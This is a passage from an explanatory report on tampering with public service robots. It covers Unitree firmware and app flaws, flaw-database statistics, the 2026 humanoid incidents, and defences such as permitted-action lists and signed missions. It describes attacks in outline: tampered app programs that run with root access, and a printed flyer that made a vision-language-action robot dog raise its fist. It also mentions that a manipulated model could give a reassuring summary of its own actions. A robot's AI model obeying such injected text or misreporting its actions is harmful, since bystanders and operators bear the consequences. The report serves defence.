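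Someone with access to a robot could use this to replace its operating system, disable it permanently, or add a hidden program that survives later updates. AHA! knew of no public method for slipping a false package into the update process without the owner's knowledge, so the attacker must first get access another way, though brief access is enough to make a lasting change. AHA! published without contacting Unitree, citing the company's past hostility to people who reported flaws.

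### Taking the robot away

A G1 folds to about 69 × 45 × 30 centimetres, and its case has wheels. MYBOTSHOP advises having two people pack the robot from the floor. One strong person could probably carry it, though not discreetly.

Most of the hardware attacks take time, and a thief can spend a week at home removing a chip or trying a connector without being interrupted. The robot may also hold the password for the operator's Wi-Fi, since it needs one to reconnect, and whatever the thief learns about shared keys applies to other robots of the same model. Borrowing can be worse for the operator than theft, because a missing robot is obvious, while one returned after a weekend with altered firmware may look unchanged.

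### Programs altered in the owner's phone

Tampering doesn't always require opening the robot. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, February 2026) describes how Laflamme and Ruikai Peng attacked a Unitree Go2 robot dog through its owner's tools.

The Go2's Android app lets users build programs by joining graphic blocks on the screen. The process then has three steps:

1. The app stores the program on the phone, including a version of it in the programming language Python.
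2. It sends the Python code to the robot, where the user can assign the program to a controller key.
3. When someone presses the key, the robot runs the code with root access.

Neither the app nor the robot checked whether anyone had altered the code after the first step. The researchers changed the copy stored on the phone, and the robot ran their version when they pressed the key. The robot saves the key assignment, so every press runs the altered program again, even after a restart. A staff member may press the key expecting the robot to do a trick.

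The flaw affected firmware 1.1.7 to 1.1.11. The researchers first found a way to send programs to the robot over the network. When Unitree asked them to repeat the attack on 1.1.11, it failed because the newer firmware had closed that channel. The software that ran these programs was still on the robot, and the researchers reached it through the phone app the same day.

Two researchers found these flaws during a week with their own robot and a $400 controller. Repeating the attack would be much quicker, but Android normally prevents one app from opening another app's files. A visitor who borrows an unlocked phone for a minute would probably fail, though someone with a specially prepared phone or longer access might succeed. An operator who leaves a shared tablet beside the robot is at greater risk.

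The app also has a marketplace where users exchange programs. VulnCheck's *Unitree Go2 Mobile Program Tampering Enables Root RCE* warns that a malicious program shared there could run on the robot of every owner who imports and uses it, without the attacker touching the robot or the phone. The flaw gives root access, but VulnCheck rates it medium severity (6.4), partly because the owner has to do something before it works.

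Unitree released version 1.1.13 on 24 February 2026 to fix the app flaw and added stricter checks on marketplace programs. Laflamme relies on Unitree's account of the fix. He notes that other Unitree products may be affected, but nobody appears to have shown the same attack on a G1. Unitree will probably leave the related network flaw open on the Go2 EDU, because developers buy that edition to send it their own programs.

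### Why owners modify their robots

Price is one reason. The reseller RoboStore lists the Go2 Pro robot dog, which does not support customers' own programs, at $3,750 (*Unitree Go2 Pro AI Quadruped Robot Dog*) and the programmable Go2 EDU at $11,200 (*Unitree Go2 EDU AI Quadruped Robot Dog*). The gap is wider for humanoids. In December 2025, an MIT laboratory recorded a quote of $60,000 for a G1 EDU with three-fingered hands, roughly four times the list price of the basic G1.

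Owners have responded by writing their own software. Hackaday's *Robodog Goes Free Thanks To Unofficial SDK* (2023) describes Free Dog, a kit that lets owners of cheaper Go1 robot dogs program them in Python. The commands range from push-ups to the exact force in a single leg, which Unitree had reserved for the EDU edition. A reader claims in a comment that hackers later unlocked the Go2 Air and Pro in a similar way. In *Upgrade from Unitree Go1 Pro to Unitree Go1 Edu*, a thread on MYBOTSHOP's forum, a staff member says that, according to Unitree, customers can't convert a Pro to an EDU, but adds that some owners have done it themselves.

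*Skynet Starter Kit* reports similar tampering with a humanoid, Unitree's consumer G1 AIR. Altering Unitree's own programs on the robot unlocked movements that its firmware forbids.

Owners argue that they paid for the motors and should be able to use them. One commenter on the Hackaday article doubted that the development money went into the programming kit, since one person could rewrite it in their free time. But the editions also differ in hardware. The Go2 EDU has an Nvidia computer and almost twice the battery capacity of the Pro. The G1 EDU has a maximum knee torque of 120 newton-metres, compared with 90 for the basic G1. If the cheaper robot has weaker parts, a movement that suits the EDU could overload it or make it fall. If only the software differs, the limit is mostly a way of charging more. The published specifications don't show which is true of the movements the researchers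 unlocked.

Privacy is another motive for tampering. Posch (2026), in *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs*, reports that the video maker Benn Jordan found suspicious traffic from his robot dog to Chinese servers and came to distrust its firmware updates. On the G1, Mayoral-Vilches captured status reports sent every five minutes with battery levels, joint positions and running programs. In a companion study, he acknowledges that the capture couldn't confirm that sound, images or maps left the robot. He also gives a rate of about 1 megabit per second to the main server, but the 187,378 bytes he counted in ten minutes amount to only about 2.5 kilobits per second, far too little for video. An owner who objects to the reports has no easy way to stop them, because the server addresses are in the encrypted configuration and the supervising program restarts any service the owner shuts down.

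When a motor fails, the maker can't easily tell whether the cause was a defect or the owner's code overloading it, so it has a reason to refuse warranty repairs on modified machines. Owners reply that new software can't be to blame for a cracked shell. Valetudo's *Supported Robots*, a guide for people who want to control their robot vacuums without the maker's cloud, notes where an owner can get in without touching the warranty seals. It also warns that many machines of one model stop working permanently if their owners try to get in.

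Before the G1 existed, Mayoral-Vilches and others studied industrial robots, accused makers of discouraging repairs to keep out competitors, and argued that owners and researchers should take robots apart. The makers' strongest reply when a robot works among strangers is safety, because a modification could hurt people who never agreed to it. MYBOTSHOP asks customers to avoid dangerous modifications and accepts no liability for damage.

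AHA! recommends signing firmware, which would stop an intruder from installing altered packages but would also stop hobbyists from installing them on their own robots. Some phone makers compromise by letting owners unlock their devices, but unlocking erases the owner's data and triggers a warning at every start. A humanoid that worked this way would let its owner experiment and would warn the next person who rents or buys it that it had been unlocked.

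### Pepper and NAO

Research on humanoid tampering began with two robots from the French company Aldebaran, later owned by Japan's SoftBank. NAO is a small walking robot for schools and laboratories, and Pepper greeted customers in shops and banks. In 2017, *Hacking Robots Before Skynet*, by Cesar Cerrudo and Lucas Apa of the security firm IOActive, reported nearly 50 flaws in robots from several makers, including NAO and Pepper. A year later, IOActive showed a NAO running ransomware that made it demand payment in bitcoin. The robot stored little valuable data, so the attack threatened the owner's business by stopping the robot from working. IOActive had reported the underlying flaws to SoftBank a year before the demonstration and knew of no fix.

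Also in 2018, Alberto Giaretta, Michele De Donno and Nicola Dragoni examined Pepper in *Adding Salt to Pepper*. Anyone on the robot's network could use its programming interface without logging in, the root account had a default password, and nothing limited the number of password guesses. Researchers later found similar flaws in Unitree's robots.

Security has improved in some ways. The G1 encrypts its configuration and changes its internal passwords at each start, and Unitree opened a reporting centre in November 2025 and pays for some findings. But a successful attack is now more serious, because a G1 can walk at up to two metres per second and can injure people by falling, whereas Pepper rolls on wheels and has weak arms. Language-model agents also give attackers a way in that neither older robot had when it was new.

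Some schools and care homes still use the old robots. SoftBank stopped making Pepper around 2020, and Aldebaran went into receivership in 2025 before a Chinese company bought its main assets. Owners of a Pepper or a NAO may therefore find it hard to learn who, if anyone, would fix a newly discovered flaw.

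## How often are deployed robots tampered with?

The published evidence is too thin to estimate, even roughly, how often strangers tamper with robots in service. Researchers have disclosed hundreds of flaws and staged many attacks on robots they controlled. Outside such tests, intruders have taken over robot vacuum cleaners in people's homes. But none of the best-known incidents with humanoids in 2026 has been confirmed as tampering by an outsider.

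News reports often mix disclosed flaws, staged demonstrations and confirmed cases of tampering. A disclosed flaw shows that someone could tamper with a robot under certain conditions. A staged demonstration shows that someone did so at least once, on a robot and in a place they chose. A confirmed case requires a robot that was working for its operator, a change the operator hadn't permitted, and evidence of the cause, such as a log, a police finding or an admission by the maker.

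### What the new flaw database counts

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public catalogue of known security flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

| Records | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All assessed records | 1,134 | 100% |
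| Attack possible over a network or from nearby | 897 | 79.1% |
| Attack requires touching the hardware | 8 | 0.7% |
| Robot-specific records | 255 | 100% |
| Attack possible over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
| Confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
| Possible serious effects on physical safety | 81 | 31.8% |

These figures count published flaws, not attacks. Each record counts once, whether nobody ever uses the flaw or thousands of people do. The group says that even its figure for physical safety is its own analysis, not a list of proven attacks. A single attack can also use several recorded flaws. UniPwn, the Bluetooth attack on Unitree robots, combines four flaws that have separate entries in the CVE catalogue.

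The numbers also depend on which robots researchers choose to study. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. A maker that sells only to a few factories may have a clean record because no outsider has ever opened one of its robots.

Better tools will probably raise the count as well. IOActive (2026) describes an experiment with Alias Robotics in which an AI agent examined consumer robots, given only each product's name and access to it. IOActive concludes that the need for expertise no longer limits such work. If so, the number of records could rise steeply even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Attackers can use similar tools, so attacks might rise too, but the database couldn't show whether they had.

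The other 128 robot records have no confirmed fix, but some of those flaws may have been repaired. Makers sometimes fix things without announcing it, as Unitree probably did with its shared Bluetooth key. Even a confirmed fix protects only the robots that receive it. The share of AI software records with a confirmed fix was 90%, perhaps because a company can update a program on its own servers more easily than a machine in someone else's building.

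VicOne, a company that sells security for cars and robots, helped build the database. The *robotichackingcommunity* team page on CTFtime, a site for hacking contests, says researchers behind VicOne's laboratory organise the community's events, while VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the community "vendor-neutral". A security company benefits when robots look unsafe, which is a reason to check how the group sorts its records. Anyone can do so because the database is open and the flaws are public.

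#### Flaws that attackers are known to have used

Radical Notion's *openrobotics Vulnerabilities*, a page compiled automatically from catalogue entries, counts 34 CVE records since 2020 for Open Robotics, the organisation behind ROS. Working attack code is public for 22 of them, but none is on the list of flaws known to have been exploited that the American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps.

TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* describes a flaw in the software of Universal Robots' industrial arms that lets someone on the same network run commands without logging in. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. When it became public, CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting it.

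These blanks are weak evidence against widespread attacks, because CISA can list only attacks that a victim noticed and someone reported. It also tracks flaws in products, so it would probably never list a case where a visitor talked a robot out of its instructions.

### Why few records involve touch

Eight touch-based records out of 1,134 don't support the conclusion that people rarely tamper with robots by hand, partly because most records in the database concern products without a body. Only 255 are specific to robots. If all eight touch-based records were among them, they would make up about 3% of that group.

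Most tampering by hand also needs no flaw. When a stranger holds down the power button on a G1 or uses a controller that the operator left on a table, the equipment works as Unitree intended. Catalogues of defects therefore don't list these acts, however often they happen.

The usual scoring system adds to the confusion because it classifies attacks by how they reach the software, not by where the attacker stands. Olivier Laflamme's attack on the G1 EDU, for example, can start from a cable that someone has to plug into the robot, but it counts as a network attack because it travels over a network connection. The system also has a "local" category, which covers someone typing at a machine's own keyboard. The 229 records that are neither remote nor touch-based may belong there, but the published summary doesn't explain them.

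Researchers focus more on flaws that work from a distance than on those that require a screwdriver and an hour alone with the robot, because a remote flaw threatens every robot of the same model. But flaws that require physical access may matter more to a museum whose robot stands in an unstaffed corridor overnight.

### Demonstrations on a stage

iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes a demonstration by VicOne at a security conference in Taiwan in 2026. The company had trained a robot dog with a vision-language-action model. The dog took up a fighting pose when it saw a picture of a boxer and made a heart sign when it saw a picture of a smiling woman. This staged test shows that a picture can trigger a robot's actions, but it doesn't measure how often deployed robots are tampered with.

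A researcher then laid a conference flyer with some large, bold text about fighting in front of the woman's picture. After the camera scanned the flyer, the dog raised its fist instead of making the heart sign. Nobody had touched the robot or its network, and VicOne's chief executive stressed that no one was steering it.

The result adds to Dorzhiev's simulated label attacks because a real camera read a printed flyer. It does not count as a case of tampering with a deployed robot, since VicOne trained the model, designed the flyer and chose the distance and lighting. The model also already had an attack pose for the text to trigger. A shop robot that can only wave and point might have misread its task, but it could not have thrown a punch.

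Contest results have the same limit. According to VicOne's figures in The Robot Report, 16 teams solved challenges 25 times at the community's DEF CON event in August 2026, and only one advanced challenge remained unsolved. Organisers normally design such puzzles to be solvable within a weekend, so the results reflect the puzzles and the players rather than how many robots in service have the same weaknesses.

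### Confirmed cases in people's homes

The clearest confirmed case involves robot vacuum cleaners. In October 2024 Australia's ABC News reported that hackers had taken over Ecovacs vacuums in several American cities that May. One owner in Minnesota heard racist abuse from his vacuum's loudspeaker, and another owner's vacuum chased a dog. Ecovacs blamed passwords that owners had reused from other services. Security researchers had separately shown how to bypass the camera's PIN.

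This was tampering under any definition, because the robots were in daily use, their owners hadn't agreed to the intrusion, and the maker acknowledged it. The owners found out because the intruders shouted. An intruder who only watched through the camera might have gone unnoticed for months.

Researchers have since reached far larger numbers of robots in other people's homes:

- Fortune (2026) profiled Sammy Azdoufal, who gained access to about 7,000 robot vacuums.
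- In October 2026 Azdoufal found that he could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the whole active fleet of 68,000 small companion robots made by Energize Lab, as TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports.
- Andreas Makris, one of the researchers behind UniPwn, found that every Yarbo lawnmower had the same root password. SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers* writes that he could control every active machine in the world. Each weighs more than 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms) and has blades.
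- The researcher who studied Shark vacuums watched more than 1.5 million serial numbers appear in one cloud region within a day. About 674,000 gave a reply linked to the feature that accepted commands.

These figures count the machines that one person could have reached. Modern Robotics & A.I. stresses that nobody hacked 674,000 vacuums, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the Shark flaw. But the cases show that a flaw can easily lead to a mass takeover when thousands of robots depend on one cloud service or share one password. Humanoids have had a similar weakness. Until July 2026, Unitree's cloud gave the G1's keys to anyone with an account.

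### The humanoid incidents of 2026

Three incidents involving humanoids in public places drew worldwide attention in 2026. Headlines called the robots rogue or said that police had arrested them, which suggests that the robots had malfunctioned. In all three incidents, the people responsible for the robot were beside it or nearby.

In Macau in March, a robot that looked like a Unitree G1 startled a 70-year-old woman in the street. Chee (2026), in *Robot In Macau Gets "Arrested" For Harassing Pedestrian*, reports that a man in his fifties was testing it for a tutoring centre's promotional events. The robot didn't touch the woman, but she felt unwell and spent the night in hospital. Police told the man to be more careful. Despite the headlines, there was no arrest, and according to the South Tyrolean news site stol.it, police didn't even confiscate the robot. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Un robot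 saisi pour harcèlement sexuel présumé contre une adolescente à Cologne* (2026) dates the incident to 12 March, but a post with a clip of it is dated 7 March, so the later date must be wrong.

The second incident took place in China's Xinjiang region. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, describes a G1 in a clown wig that hit a watching child with a spin kick. The child collapsed but was not seriously hurt. Engineers said the robot was working "as intended". If so, the kick was planned, and the organisers' mistake was arranging the show so that a child could stand too close. No official finding on the cause has appeared, so a motion fault remains possible. The only support for the claim that the robot went rogue is the title of a Reddit post.

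#### Cologne

The Cologne case is the most serious and the least settled. Shortly before midnight on 10 October, a robot about 1.2 metres tall approached a 16-year-old girl from behind outside a fast-food restaurant. Police say it touched her and made sexual movements against her. They found the robot in the boot of a car and seized it, along with the phones of its 16-year-old owner and a 19-year-old companion, who are suspected of filming and streaming the scene with commentary. Deutschlandfunk's *Sexuelle Belästigung?* (2026) reported on 12 October that detectives were investigating the incident as a sexual insult, an offence in German law, and checking whether someone had steered the robot deliberately.

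The owner says that the robot collided with the girl by accident. According to Spider's Web's *Robot zaatakował nastolatkę i zachowywał się nieobyczajnie. Wkroczyła policja* (2026), he published a short clip to support this. It shows the robot bumping into the girl from behind but not the movements described in the police statement, and it may not show the whole event. Qubit's *Tinilányt zaklató robotot kapcsolt le a rendőrség Kölnben* (2026) describes other clips online, in which the robot makes sexual gestures and one of the young men shouts at it and pulls it back. Pulling the robot back could be consistent with an accident or part of a performance for the stream.

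Reports also disagree about how far the investigation has gone. Daily Tribune's *Rogue bot* (2026) writes that police arrested the two, while Qubit and Spider's Web say they are suspects who haven't been charged. The official statement is more cautious and, according to Digitalic's *Robot "arrestato" Colonia per molestie sessuali a una sedicenne*, leaves open whether the robot was following a stored routine, being controlled remotely or using its own automatic functions. German media think the robot was a Unitree R1, a smaller and cheaper model than the G1, but police haven't confirmed this.

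This would be a tampering case only if a third person had taken control of the robot, and nobody has claimed that. If the owner steered the robot or started a stored routine, he was misusing his own machine. If the robot simply walked into her, it was an accident. The investigation may still be useful to operators because detectives have the robot and both phones. No published account of the Macau or Xinjiang cases mentions anyone examining the machine.

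#### Sorting the incidents

The table adds two accidents from 2025 that Kurier's *Kollision in Peking* describes.

| Incident | People in charge of the robot | Most likely kind | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macau, March 2026: woman startled, no contact | Man testing the robot | Operator error | Little |
| Xinjiang, reported in June 2026: child kicked | Organisers of the show | Operator error | Whether the movement went as planned |
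| Cologne, October 2026: girl touched | Owner and companion | Alleged misuse by the owner, or an accident | How the robot was controlled |
| Beijing, August 2025: running robot knocked a man down at a sports event | Competitors | Accident | Why nobody stopped it |
| Chinese factory, May 2025: Unitree H1 thrashed its limbs while hanging from a crane | Two technicians | Accident | The cause; observers suspected a programming error |

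The sorting depends heavily on what the people in charge said afterwards. An operator may prefer to blame a software fault rather than admit to poor supervision, and a hobbyist may prefer to report an accident rather than a crime. Real tampering could also have been mislabelled. If someone had sent the H1 false commands over its middleware, the video would probably have looked the same.

Video drew attention to four of the five incidents, and the Cologne case became public through a police statement after the girl complained. Sudden movements and people shouting in the street are more likely to attract attention on video than quiet tampering, such as someone instructing a robot guide to ask children for their addresses.

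### People who block, push and kick robots

Field studies of physical interference come closest to measuring how often robots are tampered with, because researchers watched a robot for a known time and counted what people did to it. The best-known studies took place in a shopping mall in Japan, where children repeatedly blocked a robot's path, insulted it, and sometimes kicked or punched it.

For *Why Do Children Abuse Robots?* (2016), Tatsuya Nomura, Takayuki Kanda and colleagues let visiting children interact freely with a robot and interviewed those who seriously abused it, including by physical contact. Over 13 days they obtained 23 usable interviews with children aged five to nine. Most said they were curious about the robot's reaction or enjoyed what they were doing, and about half believed the robot could perceive the abuse.

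Twenty-three seriously abusive children in 13 days of observation is almost two a day for a single robot. The true number was probably higher, since some children would have left before an interview or given no usable answers. The rate is per day of observation, so it can't be compared directly with the rate for a shop robot that works longer or shorter hours.

In an earlier study, *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015), Dražen Brščić and others tried to predict when abuse would happen. Their model's inputs included how long an interaction had lasted, how crowded the place was, and whether the people nearby were tall enough to be adults. The robot used the predictions to move away in time, and abuse in the mall became less frequent. A rate measured in one corner of a mall therefore depends on who else is there and wouldn't apply to an airport or a bank.

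Few of these acts are tampering. A child who stands in front of a robot makes it stop, but so does an adult who hasn't noticed it. A kick changes the robot's behaviour only if it breaks something or knocks the robot over. Still, the studies show that people routinely treat robots roughly in at least one ordinary public place, and the flaw databases contain no record of it.

Adults do it too, though the evidence consists of single cases. In September 2015, police in Yokosuka, Japan, arrested a drunk man for kicking a Pepper in a SoftBank shop after he became angry with an employee. News reports said the robot moved more slowly afterwards. This is the closest to a confirmed case of an outsider altering a humanoid in service, although he did so by damaging it. That summer, vandals in Philadelphia wrecked hitchBOT, a talking robot that had hitchhiked across Canada. In 2017, a man knocked over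 a Knightscope security robot in a car park in Mountain View, California.

Some people now deliberately obstruct delivery robots. According to Daily Tribune, a 78-year-old retired professor, Carolyn Marvin, blocked a robot cart carrying an Uber Eats order in Philadelphia on 14 October 2026. Police arrested her for disorderly conduct after she refused to move, and she says she was exercising her right to protest. She wanted to be seen, but when someone tips over a cart at night to avoid notice, the delivery company may record only a late order.

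Calculating a rate from such cases would require a company to publish how many times people interfered with its robots and how many trips or hours the robots completed. At most, news stories show how many times people interfered, and they include only the cases that reporters hear about.

### Why nobody can calculate a rate

The simplest measure of the tampering rate would be the number of confirmed cases divided by the number of robots in service multiplied by their average time in service. For humanoids, all three numbers are uncertain.

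Humanoid operators have no common scheme for reporting tampering, so data on the number of cases is especially poor. In the EU, makers of connected products have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents since September 2026, according to a press release from the security vendor Exein. These reports may eventually reveal attacks on firmware, but they are unlikely to include a ten-minute jailbreak or a battery that somebody pulls out.

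Operators would also have to notice the tampering, and a skilled intruder may leave normal-looking logs or none at all. A robot that behaves strangely for an afternoon and recovers after a restart seems to have had an ordinary fault, and such faults are common enough that few operators would investigate.

People who notice tampering have reasons to keep quiet. A rental company that admits a robot was tampered with may lose bookings, and a care home would worry families. Makers don't always welcome the news either. When Makris reported the shared password to Yarbo, the company told him it was a deliberate design decision to help with support. Exein's release mentions recent cyberattacks on supermarket refrigeration systems, which are harder to hide because the food gets warm, while a robot that gives odd answers does no such visible damage.

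The number of robots is better known but still uncertain. Estimates of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 to more than 30,000. Counterpoint puts the total at 22,000 and the share for service and guidance at 19%, which gives roughly 4,200 robots. That figure excludes robots shipped in earlier years and entertainment robots that perform among visitors, and it may include robots that are not yet in use. A robot register in China might improve the count of robots, but not of the hours they work.

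### What zero reports would show

If 4,000 humanoids worked in public places for a full year and nobody reported any tampering, how reassuring would that be?

Let λ be the average number of cases per robot per year, N the number of robots, t the time in years, and d the share of cases that somebody notices, identifies and makes public. If the cases are independent of one another, the chance of hearing about none is:

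P(no reports) = e^(−λ × N × t × d)

A common convention is to treat a rate as ruled out if it would have produced this silence less than 5% of the time. The limit is where λ × N × t × d is about 3, so the highest rate that survives is:

λ = 3 / (N × t × d)

| Share of cases that become public (d) | Highest surviving rate | Cases a year among 4,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 case per 1,300 robots | 3 |
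| 1 in 10 | 1 case per 130 robots | 30 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 case per 13 robots | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 cases per 4 robots | 3,000 |

If every case became public, a year without reports would mean that no tampering had occurred. If only one in a hundred did, 300 cases could have occurred without a report. The share that becomes public, d, is a guess, and it is surely higher for a man kicking a robot in front of the staff than for a stranger changing its system prompt over Wi-Fi. A lack of reports is therefore better evidence that the first kind of tampering is rare than that the second is.

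If there were ten times as many robots and still no reported cases, the highest possible rate per robot would fall to a tenth, but the maximum number of hidden cases, shown in the last column, would stay the same. The rate is more useful to an operator with one robot, while d is more useful to a regulator worried about the total. Better logging and reporting could raise d.

The formula also assumes that cases occur independently and at a steady rate, which isn't true of tampering that exploits flaws in robots. The risk to Unitree robots, for example, jumped when Makris posted their shared Bluetooth key. After years without a case, a worm could compromise forty robots at a trade fair in an afternoon. Zero reports over the past year would therefore be weak evidence that robots will be safe in the week after somebody publishes another key.

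## How can operators protect what a robot hears, reads and decides?

An operator can best limit what visitors talk a robot into by giving its language-model agent a short list of permitted actions and enforcing the list with ordinary code. The code blocks any action not on the list, even when the model accepts a hostile request. Checks on the speaker's voice suit homes better than shops. Plan checkers help stop harmful plans, but in published tests the checkers that caught most harmful plans also stopped harmless ones.

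### Switching the microphone on

A push-to-talk button passes sound to the speech recogniser only while somebody holds it down. For most of the day, this blocks shouts from across the hall, hidden loudspeakers and the inaudible commands that worked on phones. The button almost never fails if it interrupts the microphone's signal rather than just changing a software setting. However, visitors have to find the button and reach it. A button on the robot also doesn't keep out a hostile visitor, because anyone can press it. Staff could carry the button on a handset and decide who speaks, but then the robot couldn't talk to anybody while they were busy.

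A wake word replaces the button with a phrase. A small program compares incoming sound with the phrase and starts the speech recogniser when they match. It sometimes misses the phrase or reacts to something else. In 2020 researchers from Northeastern University and Imperial College London played television programmes to smart speakers and counted between 1.5 and 19 false activations a day, depending on the device. A shop has to tell its visitors the wake word, so the word reduces accidental activations but doesn't stop anyone from giving commands. Someone else can also speak to the robot in the seconds after a visitor says the word.

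Neither control blocks attacks through the camera. If the agent reads signs continuously, the words on a card may reach the model along with the next legitimate request.

### Recognising the speaker

Speaker verification checks whether a voice belongs to someone the operator has registered. During registration, the person speaks a few sentences, and a neural network turns the recording into a list of numbers, r, that describes the voice. It later does the same with each new utterance, giving e. The program accepts the speaker if the two lists are similar enough:

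s = (e · r) / (|e| × |r|), accept if s ≥ θ

A higher threshold θ keeps out more strangers but rejects more registered people. Engineers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of mistake are equally common. ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used network from 2020, reached about 0.9% on VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity interviews. Most commands in a shop are shorter and less clear than those recordings, so more errors are likely there.

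The risk grows with the number of registered voices, because a stranger needs to resemble only one of them. If the false acceptance rate for one voice is a, and the N comparisons are independent, the chance that a stranger passes is:

P = 1 − (1 − a)^N

If a voice-recognition program has a 1% chance of wrongly matching a stranger's voice to any one registered person, and these errors are independent, the chance that it matches the stranger to at least one person is about 4% in a household of four and 26% in a shop with 30 registered employees. The shop could lower this risk by having staff identify themselves with a badge first, so that the program compares each voice with only one record.

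A larger problem for the shop is that its robot should serve strangers, and a robot that obeyed only registered voices would ignore every customer. Voice registration suits a home better, because a few people make nearly all the legitimate requests and strangers seldom get close enough to speak. However, the robot may reject a child whose voice has changed or a guest who needs help, and registration doesn't stop a family member from misusing it.

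A shop can still use voice verification to unlock staff functions, such as moving the robot to another entrance. But staff talk in front of visitors all day, and a visitor can record them, then replay the recording or use it to make a synthetic voice.

Detection programs look for traces of replayed or synthetic speech. A loudspeaker changes the sound's frequencies, a replayed recording carries the echo of both the room where it was made and the room where it is played, and voice generators leave small irregularities. In the ASVspoof 2021 contest, the best systems had equal error rates of about 1% for synthetic speech sent over telephone lines, 16% for synthetic speech in compressed audio files, and 24% for recordings replayed in real rooms. At 24%, the program accepts about one replay in four and rejects about one genuine speaker in four. Voice generators have also improved since 2021. A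 staff function therefore needs a key, badge or PIN in addition to a voice.

### Keeping visitors' words apart from the operator's

Neither the markers in the model's input nor a filter like Dorzhiev's firewall reliably separates the operator's instructions from other text. An operator can mask written words in the camera image before the model receives it, but then the robot can't read a shelf label for a customer either. Liu and colleagues list a 2026 study that tried masking on a real robot, along with firmer instructions and a two-stage check.

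Adding a camera image to a safety filter may weaken it. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared filters in a household simulator. EMBGuard, a small model trained to spot hazards, let through 33% of hostile instructions when it read only the text and 64% when it also received the robot's camera view. The images mostly showed ordinary household objects, which Wang and colleagues suggest biased the model towards judging the instructions safe. The hostile content was in the instructions, so the result doesn't show how the filter would treat a hostile sign in the robot's view.

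Other designs keep the authority to change a task outside the language model. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) combines a controlled way of assembling the model's input with a record of the robot's state and a validation step. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) goes further and treats the model as an untrusted source of proposals. In its example, a hospital robot has to deliver medicine to one nurse station, but a notice on the way says the station has closed and names another. The new route is free of collisions, so a safety check accepts it, even though nobody with authority has approved the destination.

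In AuthGuard-R, the operator signs a structured mission with a cryptographic key before the robot starts. The mission lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, and a time limit. Every value that reaches the planner carries a label for its source, such as operator, camera, audio, memory or model, and each field of the mission accepts changes only from certain sources. An action a goes ahead in state s at time t only if:

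a ∈ Π(s, t) and S(s, a) = 1

Π is the set of actions that the signed mission allows, and S is a separate safety check that gives 1 for a safe action. Audio can't change protected fields, even if it perfectly imitates the manager's voice. To change them, the manager has to sign a new mission.

A greeter needs looser rules than a delivery robot, because visitors have to be able to decide some things. A shop could divide the decisions like this:

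| Decision | Who may change it |
|---|---|
| Aisle the robot points to | Any visitor |
| Language it speaks | Any visitor |
| What it writes to long-term memory | Staff |
| Area it may walk in | Operator, by signed mission |
| Whether it records video | Operator, by signed mission |

Chepuri and Srivastava tested the gate with two planning models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B. In 240 attack trials, the models followed the injected change 109 times, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. It also blocked 11 attacks that the researchers built by hand. Because the gate compares fields instead of interpreting language, these results mostly confirm that the code follows its rules. The trials involved no robot or simulated movement. Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge that a signature doesn't help if the signed mission is too broad, if the program that writes it picks the wrong object,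 or if the robot confuses two rooms.

### A short list of permitted actions

A permitted-action list names everything the agent may do, and a small program between the model and the motion planner rejects any other action. A greeter robot's list might include speaking, waving, pointing, turning the head and taking steps inside a marked area. Each action accepts only fixed choices, such as one of six aisles, or limited ranges, such as speeds up to a low maximum.

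Limits on a function's parameters matter as much as limits on which functions the model can call. Liu and colleagues point out that a model may give a harmless explanation even when the coordinates, speed or object to grasp have changed. If a "point" function accepts any coordinates at any speed, a visitor may be able to use it to make the robot hit someone.

Least privilege also applies to the programs behind the functions. Containing an attack like DARKNAVY's requires running the agent's program under its own account, without root access, and giving it no function that runs commands written by the model. A robot that serves the public rarely needs permission to store what visitors tell it. Without that permission, a visitor's false claim disappears when the session ends.

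A list of allowed actions has no error rate like a speech or language model's, because it doesn't depend on interpreting intentions. Rewording a rejected command doesn't change the result. But the person who wrote the list may have allowed too much or forgotten a limit. Lists of forbidden actions are weaker because the author has to foresee every danger. In Wang and colleagues' simulator, AgentSpec, a tool that checks each action against written rules, almost never delayed the robot and blocked only 3.4% of harmless instructions. But it did not intervene in 80% of attacks, and the robot caused the intended harm in 36% of attacks, compared with 48% without any protection.

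A short list of permitted actions limits the robot's usefulness. Someone has to write and test a function for each new task, and the robot will refuse some reasonable requests. Visitors can also still misuse the permitted actions. Speech is the hardest to limit, because a robot that is allowed to talk can insult people, give false directions or ask for a child's address unless another program checks its words.

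Robots that run vision-language-action models may have no named functions to list, but operators can still restrict where and how fast they move. According to *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), VLSA prevents collisions using control barrier functions, a mathematical way of keeping a system inside a safe region. These methods stop the arm from hitting things but don't check whether the robot should be reaching for an object.

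### Asking a person

The operator can require an employee's approval for a few actions. The robot sends the proposed action to a handset and waits. The handset should display the function and its details as the permitted-action program received them instead of a summary from the model, because a manipulated model could write a reassuring one. Someone other than the requester must give the approval. For riskier actions, AuthGuard-R can require approval from several people, each with their own key.

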